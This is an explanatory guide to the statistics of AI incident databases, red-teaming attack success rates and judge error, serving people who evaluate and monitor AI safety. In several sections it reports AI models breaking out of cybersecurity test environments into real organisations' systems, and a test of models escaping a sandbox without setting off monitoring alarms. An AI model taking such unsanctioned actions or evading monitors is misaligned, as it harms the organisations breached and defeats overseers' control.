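# Telling Real Trends from Chance Streaks in AI Incident and Red-Teaming Data

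## Why chance produces streaks, and what else a streak can mean

AI developers, outside testers and public databases keep records of AI behavior, such as how often a chatbot gives out forbidden instructions, how often a software agent damages something it should have left alone, and how many test questions a new model answers correctly. People use these records to judge whether a system is becoming safer, more dangerous or more capable. Often they have only a short run of results, such as three bad incidents in a month, or a week in which every jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round a model's safety training) seemed to work. A run like that may reflect a real change in the system, but chance also produces such runs when nothing has changed, and more often than most people expect.

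### Three kinds of record

An incident count is the number of harmful events recorded in real use. The AI Incident Database, a crowdsourced collection that relies on media reports, held 1,200 incidents in October 2025. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists three things that affect such a count: how often the systems cause harm per use, how much people use them (the exposure), and how readily anyone notices and reports the harm. Only the first reflects how dangerous the systems are.

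Red-teaming means attacking a model on purpose to find its weaknesses. Testers usually summarize the results as an attack success rate, the share of attacks judged to have produced the forbidden output under a stated number of tries per goal. Unlike people counting incidents, testers know how many attempts there were. But Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that the rate depends on the attack procedure, the scoring rule, the threat model and the sampling as well as on the model. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published comparisons of these rates compare unlike things.

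A capability record lists the scores of successive models on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks. Here the unwanted outcome is a wrong answer, and a streak is a series of models that each score higher than the last. If three models have equal ability, their scores will still rise in order one time in six, ignoring ties. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, complained that people commonly report benchmark results with a "highest number is best" mentality, without testing whether the differences exceed noise.

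### The vocabulary

A *trial* is one attempt with a recorded outcome, such as one prompt, one attack, or one task handed to an agent. The *failure rate* is the probability that a trial ends in the unwanted outcome. Testers can't observe this rate directly, so they estimate it from results. A tester who sends 200 attack prompts and gets 10 forbidden answers has an observed rate of 5%, but the same model might have given 7 or 14 such answers if the test had been run again.

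*Independent trials* all have the same failure rate, and the outcome of one does not affect the others. Two hundred unrelated prompts, each in a fresh conversation, come close to this. Running 20 prompts ten times each also gives 200 trials, but they are not independent, because a prompt that works once will probably work again. Treating the repeats as independent makes the result look more precise than it is. *evalci*, a 2026 Python library for comparing model evaluations, includes a correction for this mistake.

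The *standard error* measures how far an estimate typically falls from the true value because of sampling. For an observed rate r from n independent trials, it is √(r(1 − r)/n). For the tester with 10 failures in 200 prompts, it is 1.5 percentage points, and the usual 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors either side, runs from about 2% to 8%. Both can be much larger if the trials are dependent. Miller found a standard error of 1.34 points on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, compared with 0.44 from the formula for independent questions.

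A *false alarm* is a signal of change when nothing has changed. *Power* is the probability that a test detects a change of a stated size when the change is real. Suppose a lab runs 100 independent attack prompts against each new version of a model whose failure rate has been 5%, and raises an alarm at 10 or more failures. If the rate is still 5%, the alarm goes off 2.8% of the time. If the rate has doubled to 10%, it goes off 55% of the time, so the lab misses a doubling almost as often as it catches one. (These figures come from the binomial distribution, which gives the chance of each possible count of failures.)

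### How often chance makes a streak

A *streak* is a run of the same outcome in consecutive trials. Most people underestimate how long chance streaks get. Schilling (1994), in *Long Run Predictions*, reports that 63% of all sequences of 250 coin tosses contain seven or more heads in a row, while people who try to write a random-looking sequence seldom include more than four or five.

His counting method also works for failures. A streak of failures can start only at the first trial or right after a pass. In n trials with failure rate p, a streak of at least k failures has on average 1 + (n − k)(1 − p) possible starting points, and the chance of k failures in a row from each is pᵏ. Multiplying the two gives the expected number of streaks. This method counts each streak once, so four failures in a row count as one streak even though they contain two overlapping sets of three.

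To get from an expected number to a probability takes one more step. When many events are each unlikely, their total nearly follows the Poisson distribution, in which the chance of seeing none is e raised to minus the expected number. As Chen and Röllin (2013), in *Approximating dependent rare events*, explain, this stays a good approximation when events depend on one another only locally, as neighbouring streaks do. So the probability of at least one streak is about

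1 − exp(−[1 + (n − k)(1 − p)] pᵏ)

In a test log of 1,000 independent trials with a 5% failure rate, the probability of seeing three failures in a row somewhere is 11%. Such a streak has about 948 possible starting points, each with a chance of 0.000125, which gives 0.119 expected streaks. The chance that three particular trials all fail is only 1 in 8,000, and anyone who relies on that figure will badly underestimate how likely a streak is.

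The answer is very sensitive to the failure rate and to the length of the streak. The formula gives these chances of at least one streak in 1,000 independent trials:

| Failure rate | 2 or more in a row | 3 or more | 4 or more | 5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 0.1% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 5% | 91% | 11% | 0.6% | 0.03% |
| 10% | over 99% | 59% | 9% | 0.9% |
| 20% | over 99% | over 99% | 72% | 23% |

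Three failures in a row mean almost nothing in a long log with a 20% failure rate, but they would be very surprising if the rate were 1%.

Holst and Konstantopoulos (2014), in *Runs in coin tossing*, give this approximation and check it against exact values. The approximate and exact probabilities of getting 14 heads in a row somewhere in 10,000 tosses are both 26.3%. The formula is inaccurate for short streaks in short sequences. It gives a 46% chance of two heads in a row in five tosses, but the true figure is 59%.

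An analyst rarely watches only one log. Suppose a lab keeps 20 logs like the one above, one for each category of harm, each with 1,000 independent trials and a 5% failure rate. Each log has an 89% chance of containing no streak of three failures. Multiplying the probabilities for all 20 gives about a 9% chance that none contains a streak, so there is a 91% chance that at least one does, and people will talk about that log. Schilling gives the example of a roulette wheel at Monte Carlo that came up black 26 times in a row in 1913. The odds of such a run in 26 spins chosen in advance are about 1 in 68 million. But he estimates that honest roulette wheels have been spun half a billion times in all, and the longest run expected in that many spins is about 27.

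### Four explanations

In the summer of 2026, commentators disagreed about whether a streak of AI security incidents was a pattern. On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Nine days later Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its Claude models had broken into three organizations during security tests. Willison (2026) wrote on his blog the same day, "This is turning into something of a pattern," but the law firm Lowenstein wrote that two disclosures in nine days "do not establish an industry pattern". Meta and Google then turned out to have had breaches too.

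The first explanation to consider is chance, meaning that the failure rate has not changed and the streak is one of those expected from the formula.

A *shift* is a change in the underlying failure rate from one period or version to another. A new model may refuse less reliably than the old one, or attackers may have found a better method. Anthropic raised the possibility of a shift for the better because, of the three models involved in its incidents, only the newest stopped on its own once it recognized that its target was real. Anthropic was right to add that it would need more testing to be confident, because if exactly one of three equally careful models stops, there is a one-in-three chance that it will be the newest.

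*Clustering* is dependence between trials, so that one failure makes another nearby more likely. The long "hot hand" dispute is about whether basketball players score in clusters. A shared cause is enough to produce clustering. Anthropic's three incidents involved six test runs out of 141,006, and four of the six came from a single exercise whose fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the testing firm Irregular regards the breaches at Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as one issue, which it had reported to all four in late July. Counting them as four independent failures therefore counts one problem four times. A further incident that summer, at the UK government's AI Security Institute, had a separate cause. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) notes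 that the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

The remaining explanation is a change in how people produce or record the outcomes. The *judge*, the person or model that labels each outcome as a failure or not, may have become stricter, or someone may have started looking harder for failures. Anthropic searched its old test runs because of OpenAI's disclosure. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the first search missed some transcripts, in which Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January. Google's breaches took place in May and became public in September, according to *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026). A chart of incidents by disclosure date shows a burst from July to September, but much of it reflects when companies searched and made announcements.

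Several of these explanations can be true at once. There is strong evidence that the summer's incidents were clustered and that the way they were recorded changed, but it doesn't show whether the models' tendency to break into real systems had also changed.

### One log, four forecasts

Here are the last 40 trials of an invented log of 1,000 attack prompts, with a dot for each pass and an F for each failure. The whole log has 50 failures, a rate of 5%.

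```
961–970    ........F.
971–980    ..........
981–990    ......FFF.
991–1000   ..........
```

The relevant chance of such a streak is the 11% for the whole log, because the analyst showed these 40 trials only because they contain the streak. If the streak had appeared at trial 300, the analyst would have printed a different excerpt. Applying the formula to these 40 trials alone gives 0.5%, which overstates how unusual the streak is.

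The next 100 trials are more informative than the streak. What to expect from them depends on the explanation, with sizes assumed here for illustration:

| Explanation | Assumption | Next 100 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | Rate still 5%, trials independent | About 5 failures, scattered; between 1 and 10 in 98% of cases |
| Shift | Rate rose to 15% at trial 987 | About 15 failures, scattered |
| Clustering | Long-run rate still 5%, but 40% of failures lead straight to another | About 5 failures on average, in roughly three bunches; no failures at all in 4% of cases, against 0.6% under chance |
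| Change in recording | A stricter judge took over at trial 987 | About 15 failures by the new judge's labels, about 5 by the old judge's |

The alarm at 10 or more failures would catch the assumed shift about 94% of the time. The stricter judge would set it off just as often, because the shift and the stricter judge produce the same count. More trials can't separate these two explanations, so the analyst has to give the same outputs to both judges. Clustering is hard to tell from chance because 100 trials are too few. If failures cluster, the next 100 trials would still contain no two failures in a row about 30% of the time, while under pure chance they would contain such a pair about 20% of the time.

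### The order of work

These difficulties suggest an order in which to proceed.

1. Check the record. Find out whether the judge, the prompts, the number of tries, the exposure or the search effort changed along the way. If one of them did, fix that before calculating anything.
2. Size the comparison. Decide how large a change would matter and work out how many trials it takes to detect it. Without this step a quiet result may only mean that the test had little power.
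3. Test for a shift or for clustering, whichever the suspicion is about. A test for one can miss the other: in the table above, the clustered log has the same average count as the unchanged one.
4. Monitor new results with a method built for repeated looks. An analyst who checks after every trial, or across many logs, gives chance many opportunities to set off a false alarm.
5. Confirm any alarm on fresh data, with the rule for judging it written down beforehand. The streak that prompted the suspicion cannot serve as independent evidence for it.

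## Checking whether incident counts measure the same thing over time

The most familiar count of AI incidents comes from the AI Incident Database. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of the yearly AI Index, reports that this count rose from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025, an increase of 55%. Chance is unlikely to explain a rise that large. But heavier use of AI and more thorough reporting also raise the count, so the rise does not by itself mean more harm per use.

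### How an event becomes an entry

An event enters the database only after someone notices the harm and, usually, a journalist writes about it. People then submit the news reports, and editors combine all reports of one event into a single incident. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) reports that Daniel Atherton, one of the editors, attributes part of the rise to greater media scrutiny of AI. If newspapers assign more reporters to AI, the database will probably grow even if AI does no more harm than before.

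The editors also search for incidents themselves. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) lists 109 incidents added from February to April 2026 and says he had been searching news and fact-checking services in Southeastern Europe and the Balkans for cases missed earlier. The new entries include fake medical endorsements that circulated in Croatia and Bulgaria in 2024. One person has compiled about half of the reports in the database, so if one editor works differently, the annual total could change.

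Editors then decide whether AI was involved enough to qualify, and what counts as one incident. If an event has the same causes, harms and AI system as a known incident, they list it as a "variant" of that incident instead of giving it a new entry. These decisions can be close. The three break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 became three entries. But the AI Incident Database's *Claude Mythos 5* page shows a single entry for 19 unsanctioned actions by agents running on two companies' models, during tests at the UK's AI Security Institute. Loosening a criterion raises the count immediately, and McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, writes that the database, which he founded, still constantly refines its criteria.

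Companies know about many incidents that never reach the press, but McGregor explains that they avoid recording harm in writing because plaintiffs could use the records in court. The EU AI Act and California's SB 53 require developers to report the most serious incidents to the authorities. Fear of lawsuits may lower the number of incidents that become public, and reporting laws may raise it.

The OECD's incidents monitor uses software, rather than submissions and human editors, to find AI incidents in mainstream news in many languages every day. In the six months to January 2026, it averaged 326 incidents a month, nearly as many as the AI Incident Database recorded in all of 2025. Stanford HAI considers the human-edited records higher in quality, though slower to appear and skewed toward English-language media. Adding a news source or changing the software could suddenly raise the automated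 monitor's count.

The AI Incident Tracker at MIT collects no incidents of its own. It uses a language model to sort the AI Incident Database's reports by type of harm, severity and other features, so it inherits whatever bias the reports have. The classifier can't change the total, but its mistakes can create a false trend within a category. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of the 362 incidents in 2025 truly belong to some category, and that the classifier finds all 20 but wrongly adds 3% of the other 342. The category will show 30 incidents. If a better version cuts the error to 1%, it will show 23, an apparent fall of almost a quarter. An analyst should therefore classify every year with the same version. MIT reports that the classifier agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other, and advises treating its trends as indicative. (This is a form of judge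 error, which matters even more for attack success rates.)

### Whether chance could explain the rise

The Poisson distribution, used earlier to calculate the chance of a streak, is the usual starting point for counts. It describes how many events occur in a period if they happen independently at a constant average rate. Its variance (the average squared distance from the mean) equals its mean, so its standard deviation is the square root of the mean. If a database gains 100 incidents in an average year, chance alone will typically move the count by about 10.

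For the difference between two independent counts, the variances add. The calculation for 2024 and 2025 is:

- Difference: 362 − 233 = 129
- Standard error: √(362 + 233) = 24.4
- Ratio: 129 / 24.4 = 5.3

If the underlying rate of entries had been the same in both years, a difference of 5.3 standard errors would occur less than one time in a million. So the rate at which incidents entered the database almost certainly rose. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2025) reported a 56.4% increase from 2023 to 2024, and the 2025 figure continues that growth at nearly the same pace.

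Real incident counts usually vary more than a Poisson distribution predicts, because incidents share causes. If every underlying cause produced exactly three incidents, the variance of the count would be three times its mean. Similarly, one scandal can produce many news events. The OECD monitor's highest monthly count, 435 in January 2026, coincided with the scandal over people using xAI's chatbot Grok to make sexualized images of real people. That count is six Poisson standard deviations above the six-month average of 326, but this calculation assumes that news events are independent, which is implausible for that month.

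An analyst can estimate the extra variation from past monthly counts. Here is an invented year:

20, 43, 26, 17, 38, 30, 17, 42, 35, 24, 39, 29

The mean is 30 and the variance is 88.5, about three times as large. Twelve months of data give only a rough estimate of this ratio. A steady upward trend would also inflate it, so the ratio is best calculated from a period without a trend or after removing the trend.

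Suppose the next month brings 45 incidents. The Poisson standard deviation is √30, or 5.5, which puts 45 at 2.7 standard deviations above the mean. With a variance of 90 the standard deviation is 9.5, and 45 is only 1.6 above. The difference is large in practice:

| Assumption | Chance that a given month reaches 45 | Chance that at least one month in 12 does |
|---|---|---|
| Poisson, variance 30 | 0.6% | 7% |
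| Variance 90 | 7% | 60% |

The second row uses the negative binomial distribution, a standard model for counts with extra variation, and both rows treat the months as independent. An analyst who relied on the Poisson figures would investigate a monthly count of 45 as a rare event, even though most years with no real change would contain one.

The annual rise is still statistically significant after this correction. If the variance is three times the mean, the difference between 2024 and 2025 shrinks from 5.3 standard errors to 3.1. The variance would have to be more than seven times the mean to bring the difference below 1.96, the usual threshold.

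### Dividing by exposure

To find out whether AI became more harmful per use, an analyst has to divide the count by the exposure, such as requests or hours of use. Nobody has a total for all AI systems. The calculation can still be run backwards, by asking how much use would have to have grown to account for the rise:

| Assumed growth in use, 2024 to 2025 | Incidents expected at the 2024 rate per use | Change in recorded incidents per use |
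|---|---|---|
| None | 233 | up 55% |
| 20% | 280 | up 29% |
| 55% | 361 | almost none |
| 100% | 466 | down 22% |

Chance variation makes the break-even point uncertain. Under the Poisson model, the 95% interval for the rise in the underlying rate of entries is 32% to 83%.

Even the last column describes recorded incidents, and what people record can change. If more use, more press coverage and more searching by the editors each raised the number of entries by 16%, the increases would multiply to a total rise of 56%. That is slightly more than the whole rise from 2024 to 2025, and it could happen with no change in harm per use.

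Adoption figures are a weak substitute for data on exposure. According to ComplexDiscovery, a news site, the 2026 AI Index found that generative AI had reached 53% of the population and that 88% of surveyed firms had adopted AI. The share of firms can rise by at most 12 percentage points, but firms that already use AI can increase their use many times over.

The right denominator also depends on the kind of harm. Booth notes that before 2023, autonomous vehicles, facial recognition and content moderation were among the systems most often involved in incidents, but that deepfake video incidents have since outnumbered those from all three combined. Miles driven would be a sensible measure of exposure for autonomous vehicles but not for deepfakes. In 2025, reports of AI-generated misinformation and of discrimination fell while the total rose, so a single rate for "AI" would hide those declines.

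The OECD has also divided the number of incidents by the number of all AI-related events that the monitor detected in the news. The number of incidents rose, but their share of AI events remained stable, which is evidence against the idea that the press is finding AI increasingly harmful. Using this share also removes some of the effect of media attention, provided that attention to incidents and to other AI news grew at the same pace.

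The share of AI news events that are incidents can stay the same while the number of recorded incidents per use of AI changes. Suppose a monitor finds 100 incidents among 1,000 AI news events in one year and 200 among 2,000 in the next. The share is 10% both times. If people used AI 50% more in the second year, recorded incidents per use rose by a third, but if they used it three times as much, that rate fell by a third.

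Incidents also add to the denominator, because they are themselves AI events and a serious one leads to further events, such as lawsuits and government bans. After the Grok scandal, Malaysia and Indonesia blocked the chatbot and the UK's media regulator opened an investigation. If the monitor counts such follow-up stories as AI events but not as incidents, a wave of serious incidents can increase the denominator enough to hide the rise in incidents.

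A survey avoids some of these problems because it asks a known number of organizations. In a survey by the AI Index and the consultancy McKinsey, 8% of organizations reported AI incidents in both 2024 and 2025, but among those that did, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. Heavier use of AI by the same kind of firm could explain this rise as well as more dangerous AI could. The rise is also based on only the 8% of organizations that reported incidents.

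### Why recent months look quiet

Many incidents enter the database long after they happen. Of the 109 that Atherton lists, 47 took place before 2026, including 33 in 2025 and 10 in 2024. The oldest dates from July 2017. Only 45 took place during the three months in which the editors added all 109, so a chart by date of entry would show more than twice as many incidents for that period as a chart by date of occurrence.

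The chart by occurrence has a different fault, because its latest months are incomplete. At the end of April 2026, the database held 24 incidents from February, 15 from March and 6 from April. There had been almost no time to add the April incidents, so the 75% drop from February to April can't be taken as a real fall.

Epidemiologists face the same problem with late reports of disease, and the correction is simple. From past months, work out what share of incidents the database usually holds after a given delay, then divide the current count by that share. The shares below are assumptions chosen for illustration, while the counts are real:

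| Month of occurrence | Recorded by end of April | Assumed share recorded by then | Corrected estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | 24 | 80% | 30 | 6 |
| March | 15 | 50% | 30 | 8 |
| April | 6 | 20% | 30 | 12 |

Correcting for these shares removes the fall, but it also makes the estimates less precise, as the standard errors show (they come from the Poisson model and treat the shares as known). Each incident recorded for April stands for five, so one more or one fewer changes the estimate by five. An analyst who needs a reliable figure for the latest month therefore usually has to wait.

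To estimate the shares, the analyst needs dated copies of the database, since the current version doesn't show what it held six months ago. The correction also assumes that delays have stayed the same. A special search for old incidents, like the one in the Balkans, breaks that assumption, as does suddenly clearing a backlog.

Annual counts also depend on when they were taken. Our World in Data's *Annual reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2026) notes that the database keeps adding incidents to past years. Stanford HAI published the figure of 233 for 2024 in the spring of 2025, so it and the figure of 362 for 2025 are both early counts, taken at a similar age, and comparing them is reasonably fair. Comparing the early count for 2025 with an up-to-date one for 2024 would understate the rise, because late entries for 2024 have had an extra year to come in.

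### When the break-ins happened and when they became public

Anthropic disclosed its models' four break-ins between July 30 and September 9, 2026, so anyone following the news would have seen four in six weeks. They happened over a much longer period:

| Model | Break-in happened | Anthropic found it | Anthropic disclosed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January | August or early September | September 9 |
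| Claude Opus 4.7 | April to July | July 24 | July 30 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | April to July | July 24 | July 30 |
| Internal research model | April to July | July 24 | July 30 |

Anthropic began its review on July 23, after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look, and found three incidents within a day. It found the fourth later, because it was gathering transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and Claude found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

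The AI Incident Database can't fully undo this bunching. Its *Incident 1628* (2026), the entry for the Mythos 5 break-in, gives July 30 as the incident date because Anthropic had not said when the break-in happened, so the editor used the disclosure date instead. The database lists the January break-in under September. But its entry for the tests at the UK's AI Security Institute uses July 26, the day the unsanctioned actions began. A monthly chart therefore mixes disclosure dates with event dates, and an analyst studying a burst of incidents should read the editors' notes before counting.

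The dates when the break-ins happened give little sign of an increase. If each of the four had been equally likely to happen on any day from January 1 to July 23, when Anthropic stopped its security tests, there would be a 41% chance of at least three falling in April or later. This assumes that Anthropic ran tests at a constant rate. All four, including the one from January, were also caused by the misconfigured environments of Anthropic's test partner, and a shared cause adds the kind of extra variation described above.

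Anthropic's searches also show how much a rate depends on its denominator. The six runs among the 141,006 in the first search give a rate of about 4 per 100,000. The full set of seven runs among 481 million transcripts gives about 1.5 per 100 million, which is nearly 3,000 times lower. The lower rate is not reassuring, because the larger search included many transcripts from work unrelated to hacking, in which a break-in was hardly possible. The most useful denominator would be the number of runs in which a model was told to attack something and had a working internet connection.

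Future counts from Anthropic will not be comparable with those from before July. Until then, Anthropic generally checked its evaluations by reviewing a sample of transcripts afterwards. It has since added software that monitors for escapes in real time, and has extended its monitoring to most other internal use of AI agents. If reviewers had randomly sampled one transcript in ten, they would have had a 48% chance of missing all seven runs. Switching from such a sample to complete review would multiply the number of runs found by about ten, even if the models' behavior had not changed.

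### Forecasting the counts

Entrants in an AI forecasting hackathon used Poisson regression to predict how many incidents the database will record. In their model, the expected count grows by a constant percentage each year, but the growth rate can change around 2021. To correct for reporting delay, they scaled up the count for the latest, incomplete year based on how entries had arrived in the past. They predict 6 to 11 times as many recorded incidents a year by 2030.

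To test the method, they fitted it to earlier years and compared its predictions with the actual counts for 2022 to 2024. It did much better than a simple extension of the recent average in 2024, when incidents surged, but it didn't do better in every year. They then used the errors from these tests to set the width of their 90% prediction intervals. Three years are too few to check whether such intervals contain the true count 90% of the time. If a method's intervals contained it only 70% of the time, and its errors in different years were independent, they would still contain it in all three years 34% of the time.

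A sixfold to elevenfold increase over five years means growth of 43% to 62% a year. The count grew by 55% in 2025, so the forecast is close to a continuation of recent growth. It would come true if AI did more harm, but also if press coverage and the editors' searches kept expanding at the same pace.

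## Checking whether attack success rates can be compared

Red-teamers know how many attacks they sent, so their results avoid the problem of unknown exposure that makes incident counts hard to interpret. Comparing two attack success rates is still difficult because each depends on choices the testers made. Chouldechova and colleagues argued in January 2026 that two rates can support a conclusion about safety if they estimate comparable quantities and each does so accurately. In a drug trial, a higher two-year survival rate on a new drug than three-year survival rate on the old one wouldn't show that the new drug is better, even with more patients.

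### What has to match

Three choices determine what an attack success rate estimates. The *goals* are the forbidden outputs testers try to obtain, such as a guide to setting up a phishing website. The *success criterion* determines which responses count as successes. The *aggregation* combines the results of several tries at one goal into a single result. Testers often count a goal as met if any try succeeds, so the rate is usually the share of goals met, and a goal with one success in 50 tries counts as much as a goal with 50.

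Goals can differ in how harmful they are. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a jailbreak study with 160 supposedly harmful prompts and found that models had answered 31% to 52% of them on the first try, with no attack. One of the prompts asked how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. Of the ten prompts about political activities, they considered only one to be a prompt that a model would clearly violate OpenAI's policy by answering. They considered seven borderline and two harmless. Suppose a fifth of a test's prompts are harmless, and the model answers all of those and 5% of the rest. Its attack success rate is 24%. If the testers remove the harmless prompts before testing the next version, the rate falls to 5% even if that version behaves the same.

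The success criterion has to match too, including which attempts count in the denominator. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether models could break out of a simulated sandbox, a closed environment for running code, without setting off an alarm. A Chinese news report on the tests, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives a success rate of 45% for Claude Mythos 5.2 in the weakest sandbox, compared with under 15% for earlier models. But this rate excludes episodes in which the model refused, which made up 64% of the total for Mythos 5.2. It succeeded in about 16% of all episodes. The 45% is the better guide to what the model can do when it tries. To compare how often models succeeded across all episodes, an analyst also needs the earlier models' refusal rates.

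Aggregation produced the most lopsided comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues describe. The inventors of one attack method reported that it succeeded on 89% of goals, compared with 31% for an older method. But they gave their own method 392 responses per goal and the older one a single response, so we can't tell from these two rates whether the new method is better.

### One try or a hundred

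If each independent try at a goal succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 1%, this is 9.6% for 10 tries and 63% for 100. But a single-try rate of 1% doesn't mean that every goal has a 1% chance. It is an average over goals, and very different sets of goals can have the same average:

| Assumption | 1 try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 392 tries |
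|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every goal has a 1% chance per try | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | 98% |
| A tenth of goals have a 10% chance per try, the rest none | 1% | 6.5% | 10% | 10% |
| 1% of goals always succeed, the rest never | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The same single-try rate can therefore support opposite conclusions. In the top row, a patient attacker can get almost anything, so the developer needs to limit retries or make the model more reliable on every goal. In the bottom row, retries are useless, and the developer should fix the few goals on which attacks always succeed. These two rows are the extremes, so if an analyst knows only that the single-try rate is 1%, the rate within 100 independent tries could be anywhere from 1% to 63%.

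The number of tries per goal can reverse a ranking. Suppose model A has a 1% chance of failing on each try, whatever the goal, while model B always fails on 3% of goals and never on the others. A has the lower attack success rate with up to three tries per goal, but B does with four or more.

Real models show the same effect. Chouldechova and colleagues tested a chat model under 49 sampling settings (the options that control how randomly it picks its words). The single-try success rate stayed near 20% in almost all of them, but the success rate within 49 tries varied widely because some settings gave many more goals a small chance of success. In another experiment, they sent a model the plain prompts, with no attack added, and at least one of 50 responses succeeded for 83% of the goals. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had reached 88% on the same model with about as many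 tries. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point gap is not exact, but most of that method's apparent success could have come from retrying.

An analyst with a full log can put two tests on the same footing. If testers tried a goal n times and succeeded c times, the chance that k tries picked at random from those n include a success is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 2 successes in 50 tries, the chance for 10 tries is 36%. Averaging this over all goals gives the 10-try rate. The calculation is impossible if the testers saved only whether each goal was eventually met.

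### When the judge makes mistakes

A judge can miss real failures, and it can also flag harmless outputs. Its *sensitivity* is the share of real failures it catches, and its *false positive rate* is the share of harmless outputs it wrongly flags. On average,

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + false positive rate × (1 − true rate)

Suppose that 2% of attacks truly succeed and that the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 3%. The observed success rate is then 1.8% + 2.9% = 4.7%, so most of the outputs the judge flags are harmless. Switching to a judge with the same sensitivity but a false positive rate of 1% lowers the observed rate to 2.8%, a fall of 41% with no change in the model. If the old judge stayed in place and the true rate halved to 1%, the observed rate would fall by only 18%, from 4.7% to 3.9%.

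Using the same judge for both models doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, because the judge may make different mistakes on each. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models both have a true attack success rate of 50%, and the judge labels 80% of each model's outputs correctly. For one model, the judge catches 76% of failures and wrongly flags 16% of harmless outputs, which gives an observed rate of 46%. For the other, it catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 30% of harmless outputs, which gives an observed rate of 60%.

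One research team noticed that its judges often mistook a particular safe behavior of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, a mistake they rarely made on other models. In the same team's results, a rule-based judge put the attack success rate at 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the judge, the rates were 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet, so which model looked safer depended on the judge.

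### Correcting for the judge

Rearranging the formula for the observed rate gives a correction:

true rate = (observed rate − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate)

In the example, (4.74 − 3) / (90 − 3) gives 2%. The analyst has to estimate the judge's two error rates from outputs that people have also labelled, and this adds uncertainty. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance of the corrected rate. Writing r for the observed rate, t for the corrected rate, s for the sensitivity and f for the false positive rate, it is

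[ r(1 − r)/n + (1 − t)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + t² s(1 − s)/m₁ ] / (s − f)²

where n is the number of attacks, m₀ the number of harmless outputs that people labelled, and m₁ the number of real failures they labelled.

Suppose the testers ran 2,000 attacks and people labelled 500 harmless outputs and 100 failures. The usual formula, which ignores the judge's mistakes, gives a standard error of 0.5 points and a 95% interval from 3.8% to 5.7%, which excludes the true rate of 2%. The corrected rate is 2% with a standard error of 1.0 points, so its interval runs from about zero to 4%. About 70% of the variance in the corrected rate comes from uncertainty about the false positive rate. Even an unlimited number of attacks would only reduce the standard error to 0.9 points, while labelling 5,000 harmless outputs instead of 500 would reduce it to 0.6.

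The correction assumes that the judge's error rates are the same in the labelled outputs as in the test, but it allows the share of failures to differ. The analyst can therefore collect the number of failures and non-failures that the calculation gives. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten of each first and using the results to decide how to divide the rest.

With few human labels, the correction can give impossible answers, such as a negative success rate when the observed rate is 2.5% and the estimated false positive rate is 3%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the failure rate and the judge's error rates together, and restricts the error rates to a range that is plausible given the human labels. This adds a little bias but reduces noise. The method reduced mean squared error by up to about 9%, and by up to about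 30% when it also grouped outputs by the judge's confidence.

For a comparison between two versions, it is often simpler to have one judge label both sets of saved outputs. If it makes the same mistakes on both, the false positive rate cancels when the analyst subtracts one observed rate from the other, and dividing by (sensitivity − false positive rate) gives the true difference. People still need to label some outputs from each version to check that the mistakes are the same. (A judge that changes while monitoring is under way needs separate treatment, which comes later.)

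### Total evaluation error

Besides choosing a judge, testers choose the wording of its instructions and the sampling settings. All of these choices affect the result, but the usual standard error ignores them. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) calls the combined uncertainty "total evaluation error" and estimates how much each source contributes.

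For the safety part of the study, Messing collected responses from four models to 36 prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, and dropped three refusals, leaving 141 responses. Three judge models labelled these repeatedly under varied instructions and settings, and a statistical model divided the variance of the average score among its sources. Differences between the judges accounted for 43.8%. Another 29% came from judges disagreeing about particular responses or reacting differently to the instructions. The wording of the instructions by itself contributed less than 0.5%.

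In this application and another on political ideology, the naive standard errors were 53% to 70% too small. An apparent difference of three standard errors would shrink to between 0.9 and 1.4 after the correction and would no longer be significant. Adding test items makes the naive interval worse, because the interval narrows while the error from the choice of judge stays the same. Using three judges and three versions of the instructions halved the standard error at nine times the cost. The full design cost 120 times as much as the simplest one and reduced the standard error by only about five percentage points more.

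Messing's correction accounts for how much the result might change with other judges. This is appropriate when two laboratories with different judges publish rates for their models. It is too cautious for an analyst who uses the same fixed panel throughout, and Messing's simulations confirm that the intervals are then too wide. Three judges also provide little data for estimating how much judges in general disagree.

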